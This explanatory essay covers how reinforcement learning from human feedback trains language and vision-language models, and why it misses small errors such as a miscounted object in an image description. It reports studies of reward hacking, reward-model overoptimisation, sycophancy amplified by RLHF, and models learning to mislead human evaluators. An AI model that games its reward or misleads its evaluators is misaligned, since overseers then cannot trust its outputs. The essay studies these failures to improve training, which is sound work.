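# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limits in catching small visual errors

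## How language models came to be trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the separate model scores highly. Developers of most chat assistants use some version of it. An answer that is good except for one small factual error is a hard case for the method, and a description of a picture has many places where such an error can occur.

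Take a photograph, shot in late-afternoon sun, of three red bicycles leaning against a white wall. A brown dog lies to the left of them, and a painted sign over the door reads BAKERY. One model produces this description:

> Four red bicycles lean against a whitewashed wall on a quiet street in the late-afternoon sun. A brown dog dozes on the pavement to their left, and a painted sign above the doorway reads BAKERY. The scene feels unhurried, like a small town at the end of a working day.

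Another produces this:

> Three red bicycles lean against a white wall. A brown dog lies to their left, and a sign over the door reads BAKERY.

A person choosing the better description overall could well pick the long one, because it reads better and gives more detail, and they would notice the wrong number of bicycles only if they counted. Another person might count them and pick the short one. In either case, the label added to the training data records only which description the person preferred and doesn't mention the bicycles.

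### Prediction, then imitation

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. At each position in a passage it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of the whole passage is the product of these:

$$p(s) = \prod_t p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to maximize the probability it assigns to a very large body of text. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) attribute the model's command of language, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities to pretraining.

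A good predictor need not do what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give a nice example. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing prompts, two about children and one about a young man. As a continuation of a web page this is quite sensible, since a page with one writing prompt on it probably has others. (The researchers hand-picked the request to make their point, though not the output.)

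The obvious remedy is to have people write good answers to a set of requests, then train the model to imitate them with the same next-token objective as before. This step, supervised fine-tuning, helps a good deal, and RLHF pipelines still usually begin with it. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. If the human-written description of the bicycles has "three" and "lean", the objective adds no heavier penalty for replacing "three" with "four" than for replacing "lean" with "rest". It also pulls the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones.

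Liu and colleagues also note that good demonstrations are expensive, and that for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

Researchers turned to comparisons partly because imitation could not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of words. With comparisons, a person can in principle reject an answer because it contains a made-up fact. It is much less clear whether people do this when the fact is the number of bicycles in an image, and whether the training signal preserves that judgment.

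### The three stages

The usual method is the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. It has three stages, and they gathered a separate set of prompts for each.

The first stage is the imitation step, on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers write the answers, and the model trains to reproduce them.

Next, the model generates several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and labellers say which they like better. Two responses to the same prompt, together with the label, make up a preference pair. The researchers then train a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred responses tend to get the higher number.

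The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself, which used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. At this stage the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty for drifting from the imitation model keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

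Two features of this arrangement matter for small errors. People take no part in the last stage, so a mistake that the reward model does not detect does not lower the policy's reward. The reward model also scores the response as a whole. In the bicycle example, the policy would get one score for some fifty words, including "four".

### What the labellers had to decide

The method came to language models from simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents in behaviours that a person can recognise but for which nobody can easily write a reward. Others had already trained agents on human rankings, but on simpler problems. In the 2017 work, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and had to "select the one in which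 better things happen." They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and typically decided in three to five seconds.

In all eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 such labels per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were hard to judge. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

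Contractors in these experiments were given one or two perceptual criteria per task for deciding which clip was better. For the one-legged robot in its ordinary task, they looked first at whether its centre moved to the right and then, if the clips were roughly equal on that, at how high the centre was. For a robot arm, they looked at how close a green dot stayed to a red one.

The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues note in the appendix that they removed those penalties because a person watching a clip cannot see torque, so a reward that includes it is a poor match for human preferences. A learned reward can only reflect what the people comparing clips could notice. A fourth bicycle is visible but easy to overlook, and a labeller who misses it leaves the same gap in the data.

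Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers compared two summaries at a time and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers asked them to consider, roughly in order of importance, whether a summary captured the essence of the post, whether it was clear and whether it was accurate, followed by its purpose, concision and style, but said there were no hard rules for trading one against another. The team also trained labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and measured how often they agreed with researchers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

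Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. When labellers rated separate qualities of the summaries, the feedback models scored higher on all of them, especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes.

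The same experiments contain the best early evidence that a reward model can pick up small errors. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries and swapped who did what to whom. The larger reward model scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% in which a separate group of people preferred it. So learning from comparisons does not rule out sensitivity to detail. But the conditions were favourable, because the summaries ran to fewer than 48 tokens, the labellers and the model both had the whole of a short source text, and the labellers were unusually carefully trained. Even here, when an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the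 time. A bias against shorter text is especially unwelcome when the correct description of the bicycles is the short one.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything that customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and also consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, the researchers put helpfulness first for the training data, and told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

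Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

That is a large improvement, but about one response in five still contained invented content, on tasks where the labeller could have checked every claim against the prompt. The researchers got these figures by having labellers mark whether each response contained made-up content. The reward model was trained on the rankings, not on marks of this kind.

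In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers the loosest instructions, mostly leaving them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers chatted with models from Anthropic, another AI developer, and saw two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In a separate exercise they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers used as the example to avoid. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against reading much into that.

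The researchers also acknowledged that they told workers lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though clicking a link is one of the easiest checks to make. When the researchers labelled a sample of comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

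One of their test cases resembles the two descriptions of the bicycles. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests Google. The other is a confident, well-organised explanation that gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). The reward model scored the second reply far higher, although the test labelled the first as better. The comparison is not quite fair, since plenty of people would find "I don't know" useless. Bai and colleagues also point out that a person wrote the bad reply, so it may not resemble the machine-written text on which the reward model trained. Still, in every one of its confident mistakes on that test, the reward model scored a polished but misleading reply above an honest but unhelpful one.

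Over five years, the question for labellers widened from whether a robot moved correctly to which of two replies was better overall. *Generic preference data* consists of preference pairs labelled for overall quality, with no instruction to find or mark particular errors. It spread because it is cheap to collect and can cover any subject.

### Adding images

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by joining an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what is in and around each patch. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then receives the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and predicts the answer token by token, as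 it would after text alone.

Multimodal models are trained in the same way as text models, with images added. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases. The first uses captioned images to bring the encoder's output into line with the language model, the second fine-tunes on questions and answers about images, and the third trains on preferences. When the paper was written, most multimodal models had stopped after the second phase.

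Because the encoder is joined to a language model, a wrong count can start in either part, and a reader sees the same answer, "four", in both cases. The encoder may blur the bicycles together so that their number never reaches the language model. Or the number may reach the language model, which then outputs a different word that fits the sentence just as well.

A *perceptual error* is a claim in a response that the image contradicts; many papers call it a visual hallucination. The photograph of the bicycles allows for all the main types:

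- **Object:** the description mentions a cat, and there is no cat.
- **Attribute:** the bicycles are blue.
- **Count:** there are four of them.
- **Position:** the dog lies to their right.
- **Text in the image:** the sign reads BREWERY.

Yu and colleagues break down the errors in one set of about 1,400 responses that people had corrected by hand. Objects made up 41.2% of the errors, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5% and attributes 10%, and actions and other errors made up the rest. The breakdown has no separate class for misread text. Position, number and attribute errors together outnumbered wrong objects in this set, though the shares will differ with other images and other models. These errors can be as small as one word, and a sentence that says "three" instead of "four" is just as fluent.

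Bai and colleagues had already suggested that methods other than human feedback might be better for training honesty, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgement. One alternative is the verifiable reward, a score that a fixed rule computes by comparing the response with a known correct answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, a response that ends in 42 earns one point and any other response earns none, however well it is written. The number of bicycles could also serve as a known answer once somebody has counted them, but no such rule exists for judging whether the street feels unhurried.

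## What a comparison teaches a reward model, and what it leaves out

The formulas used in reward-model training and reinforcement learning are short enough that we can work out by hand what happens to a detail labellers usually miss.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ then depends only on the difference between their scores:

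$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For an image task, $x$ is the picture together with the request. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimise as

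$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the winner of a pair, $y_l$ is the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs. The loss is large when the model gave the loser the higher score.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons can recover only those differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. With plenty of data, the difference between two responses' scores settles where the predicted win rate equals the real one. If one response beats the other in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, its lead, or margin, is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

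The margin reflects how consistently people chose one text over the other, not how strongly they preferred it. When everyone notices a trivial flaw and slightly prefers the text without it, the margin is much larger than for a serious error that few people notice.

### From scores to a policy

The reinforcement learning stage weighs reward against drift from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the imitation model. As a formula, its objective for the policy $\pi$ is

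$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that drift.

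This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence and gathering terms turns the objective into $\beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. In words, the optimal policy takes each response's reference probability, multiplies it by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, and normalises.

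For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because there are far too many possible responses. PPO only approximates $\pi^*$ from sampled responses.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sampling. Solving the formula for the score gives

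$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

When this goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and drops out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. DPO starts from the same preference model and objective as RLHF, so the margins implied by the labellers' choices matter just as much.

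### The bicycles in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a labeller compares two descriptions of equal length and otherwise equal quality, one mentioning three bicycles and the other four. The labeller notices the wrong count 20% of the time and then picks the correct description. Otherwise they choose at random. The correct description wins $0.2 + 0.8\times0.5 = 60\%$ of comparisons, so the margin for the correct count is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$.

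If labellers pick the longer of two correct descriptions 70% of the time, the margin for length is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$.

The long description with four bicycles and the short one with three differ in both length and accuracy. If the margins add, the long, wrong description leads by $0.85-0.41=0.44$, a mild preference equivalent to winning 61% of comparisons. But at $\beta=0.1$, optimisation multiplies its odds against the short, correct description by $e^{4.4}$, or about 81. If the reference policy was equally likely to produce either, the optimised policy produces the wrong one about 81 times as often as the right one.

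The result depends heavily on how often labellers notice the error:

| Labellers notice the error | Correct text wins, at equal length | Margin for the correct count | Lead of the long, wrong text | Its odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.65 | multiplied by about 640 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.44 | multiplied by 83 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.62 | 0.23 | multiplied by 10 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.85 | 0 | unchanged |
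| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | −0.25 | divided by 12 |

If labellers notice the error with probability $q$ and otherwise pick at random, the correct text wins $(1+q)/2$ of comparisons at equal length. The reward model ranks a shorter correct text above a longer incorrect one only when this exceeds 70%, the rate at which the longer of two equally correct texts wins. Labellers must therefore notice the error more than 40% of the time. If the longer text won 80% of comparisons, the threshold would be 60%.

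If a verifiable reward replaced the learned one and gave one point for "three" and nothing for any other number, the short, correct description would score one point more than a wrong description of any length. The size of that point is arbitrary. It affects how strongly optimisation favours the correct description, but not which description it favours.

The comparison so far leaves out a third possibility, a long description with the right count. Its learned reward is the highest of the three, 0.41 above that of the long description with the wrong count. So the factor of 83 doesn't mean that preference training must make descriptions less accurate.

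Suppose the reference policy writes long and short descriptions equally often, and gets the count wrong in 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Half of all its descriptions are then wrong. With weak optimisation, at $\beta=1$, the share of wrong descriptions rises slightly, to 52%. At $\beta=0.1$ it falls to about 6%, because the small margin for accuracy now multiplies the odds of a correct count by 58 among descriptions of the same length, and most of the output is long and correct. But if the reward model never learned the 0.41 margin, optimisation favours only length, and the share of wrong descriptions at $\beta=0.1$ rises to 80%. The result therefore depends largely on whether the reward model learns the small margin and whether the policy can produce a long description with the right count.

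Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that weak optimisation makes an unwanted trait more common if, under the reference policy, responses with the trait have a higher average reward than responses without it. In the example above, wrong descriptions have an average reward of 0.68 and correct ones 0.57, so errors increase at first. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses in each group, which can reverse the increase, as it does here. The effect is small when the reference policy almost always gives the right answer.

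They tested the idea on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing the mistake scored higher on average and fell on the others.

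### If the assumptions fail

The example assumes that margins add, which has some basis. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Length and a correct count could be two of those features, but people may not combine them by adding.

Perhaps labellers who spot the fourth bicycle always reject the long description, and only the others choose by length. The short, correct description then wins $0.2+0.8\times0.3=44\%$ of the time. The long one still leads in reward, but by 0.24 instead of 0.44, and optimisation at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies its odds by 11 instead of 83. The short description takes the lead once labellers notice the error more than 29% of the time, though that exact threshold shouldn't be given much weight.

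Labellers may also notice a smaller share of the errors in a long text, because it has more claims to check. If they notice only 10% of the errors in the long description, the factor goes back up to about 200.

An average noticing rate of 20% might mean that every labeller has a one-in-five chance of catching any given error, or that every labeller catches the one error in five that is glaring and nobody catches the other four. In the second case, the data contains a strong signal against glaring errors and no signal against the rest, and hiring more labellers of the same kind would not help catch the errors they miss.

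### One label for the whole description

An overall label doesn't record why the labeller made the choice. Even if the labeller rejected the long description because of the fourth bicycle, it is hard to determine during training which words deserved the credit or blame.

Suppose the long description wins. DPO then raises the probability of that text and lowers the probability of the short one, more strongly when the policy currently favours the short one. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update pushes "Four" up with the same weight as "BAKERY" and pushes "Three" down along with everything else in the short description. Only other pairs, in which the correct count won, can push the other way.

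*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training vision-language models on human feedback, divides the difference between a winning and a losing response into three parts. The first is the behaviour people really prefer, such as accuracy. The second is shallow patterns that happen to accompany that behaviour, such as words that appear more often in winning responses. The third is random variation in phrasing. An overall label mixes all three. The random variation means that training needs more data, and the shallow patterns can lead to reward hacking, where a policy earns high reward without the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers also found that annotators often couldn't agree on how to rank long image descriptions when each had its own strengths and errors.

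Many pairs carry no information about counting. Shapira and colleagues note that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can change the average reward of one group relative to the other. Similarly, a pair can contribute directly to the margin for correct counts only if one response has the right count and the other doesn't. If both descriptions wrongly include four bicycles, the mistake cancels out. In generic preference data, many prompts give the model nothing to count, and two responses from the same model may well share a mistake. When they differ on the count, they will usually differ in other ways too.

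Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a coin toss at two standard errors takes about 100 pairs that differ only in the count. If one pair in 200 were like that, a developer would need 20,000 comparisons for counts alone. A reward model's task is also harder than this calculation assumes, because the model isn't told which feature to measure and has to learn that these pairs share a mismatch between a word and an image. But it can also learn something from pairs that differ in other ways, so the figure is only a rough guide.

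### Optimising against an imperfect score

A reward model can be right about most ordinary responses and still be a poor target for optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. The reference model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward depends partly on acceptability and partly on something spurious, and it is highest for the third answer. On ordinary samples the reward looks informative, because it ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely appears. Optimisation then shifts probability onto the third answer, the least acceptable of the three.

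Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in training. Using people would have required an enormous number of labels, so they replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They generated pairs of responses and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They produced 100,000 comparisons in total and kept a tenth for testing.

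They then optimised against the proxies using PPO and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They tracked the gold score throughout.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

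$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first term is the early gain, and the second is the damage that grows as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$.

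Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which delays and softens the decline. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data, so the proxy would keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even ones that are too long. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but the gold score would keep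 rising.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. This limitation matters for the bicycles, because a labeller who overlooks the fourth one creates the second kind of gap. If the gold model missed the same errors, the score it gives could keep rising while the descriptions became less accurate.

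*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, even though they have no separate reward model. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

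*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that a policy can overoptimize a reward based on a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In one run, trained on medical questions and evaluated on a separate health benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

An imperfect reward does not necessarily produce a decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response still ranks them all correctly. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of response that optimisation selects. Consistent with this, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to errors among the highest-scoring responses. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close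 to the best achievable win rate at moderate divergence.

This result is discouraging for catching small visual errors. The highest-scoring descriptions are likely to be long and well written, so they differ mostly in whether the details are right. A reward model that scores accurate descriptions only slightly above inaccurate ones is least useful for choosing among them.

A reward model that does better on held-out comparisons may not train a better policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. On validation tasks, they beat versions that only give an answer, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once researchers used them to train a policy.

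### Would more or better comparisons help?

A reasonable objection is that the example describes poor data, and developers could collect better data. They could gather more comparisons, choose pairs that isolate a detail, or get labellers to look more closely. These changes would affect the margin in quite different ways.

More data of the same kind doesn't raise the 0.41 margin, but it makes the reward model more likely to learn that margin. As the bicycle example showed, this may help a great deal. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

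However, the returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$. The gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, the comparisons don't contain enough information for further improvement. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed the predicted dependence on $M$ closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in a couple of settings. If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%.

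The trend also held when added noise changed a third of the labels at random. This suggests that careless mistakes are less of a concern, because they tend to average out, unlike a preference for longer text that labelers share. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, bias in the labels passes into the reward even with unlimited comparisons.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes is more promising than collecting them all at the start, because the reward model then trains on the kind of response it will score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of this with a gold model as the labeller. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, especially when they trained each new reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after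 the fourth. The labels again came from a gold model, so the experiment did not test whether repeated collection helps with errors that the labeller misses every time.

The margin is larger when the two descriptions differ in only one detail. Suppose one says "three" where the other says "four". Length can't affect the choice, and the labeller can see what to check. If labellers notice the error 95% of the time and guess otherwise, they choose the correct text in 97.5% of comparisons. The margin is then 3.7, more than four times the margin for length. Asking people to correct the wrong segment of a response produces pairs of this kind.

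Once somebody has counted the bicycles for such a pair, a verifiable reward could use the count directly. The pairs would still have one advantage, because a reward model trained on them might generalise to photographs in which nobody has counted the bicycles. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for known answers as a weakness of rule-based checking, because such answers can be hard to obtain and hard to compare with a response. It also describes reward models that output only a score as prone to reward hacking.

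Better labelling can make a large difference even without special pairs. In the table, raising the noticing rate from 20% to 50% turns the long, wrong description's 83-fold advantage into a 12-fold disadvantage. The Bradley-Terry model allows this improvement, but whether ordinary labellers get anywhere near 50% with their usual time and instructions is an empirical question.

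## What people notice and miss when they compare responses

In the bicycle example, the short, correct description scored higher only if labellers noticed a wrong count more than 40% of the time. Researchers have measured similar rates, though mostly for text.

### Overall ratings and particular errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself, stating something false ("factuality") or misrepresenting material in the request ("inconsistency"). Inconsistency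 is the closest of the ten to a perceptual error, because the labeller has the source on the screen, as they would have a photograph.

A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it by much less. Four kinds had no effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so that result means little.

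The researchers checked whether the crowdworkers were paying attention by slipping in texts written for a different request. The crowdworkers rated these below the other text in the pair over 97% of the time, so general inattention doesn't explain the low weight they gave factuality. Part of that low weight may be an artefact, however. The regression relied on the second group's marks, and if that group missed many false statements, the regression treated texts with errors as error-free, which would make it underestimate how much errors lowered the ratings. Members of that group also agreed with each other less about factuality than about anything else (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals).

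Crowdworkers also marked the misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on what the user asked for. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an impression of the whole text, which then affects how they judge the parts.

### A confident tone

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts with an error were:

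| Tone of the text | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors of both kinds in the assertive texts, but crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers found inconsistencies at 58% of the researchers' rate in cautious texts, 33% in texts written without instructions about tone, and 13% in assertive texts.

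These ratios only approximate noticing rates, because the researchers checked only a subset, the crowd's figures combine several people's marks on each text, and a crowdworker can mark an error that isn't there. But these crowdworkers had a list of errors to look for and were told to use Google or Wikipedia for factual errors. Someone who only has to say which text is better has less reason to check. If the noticing rate for the bicycles were 33%, the long, wrong description would still be preferred more often, and optimisation at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply its odds by about 5. At 13%, the factor would be about 350.

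Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). It isn't clear which causes which, since a good answer may sound more assured. Raters also liked longer texts, until the texts became repetitive.

### Judging an answer against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people extra for correct judgments. One task used 35 native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a separate task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. In both tasks, people judged one output at a time rather than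 comparing two.

Before any RLHF, the readers accepted 41% of wrong answers on one set of questions and 47% on another, and the programmers accepted 30% of faulty programs. Five thousand tokens is about 3,700 words. Almost nobody can read that in three minutes, so the readers had to search for the relevant part and trust the argument for the rest. A photograph takes less time to look at, but a long description of one can easily contain twenty claims to check.

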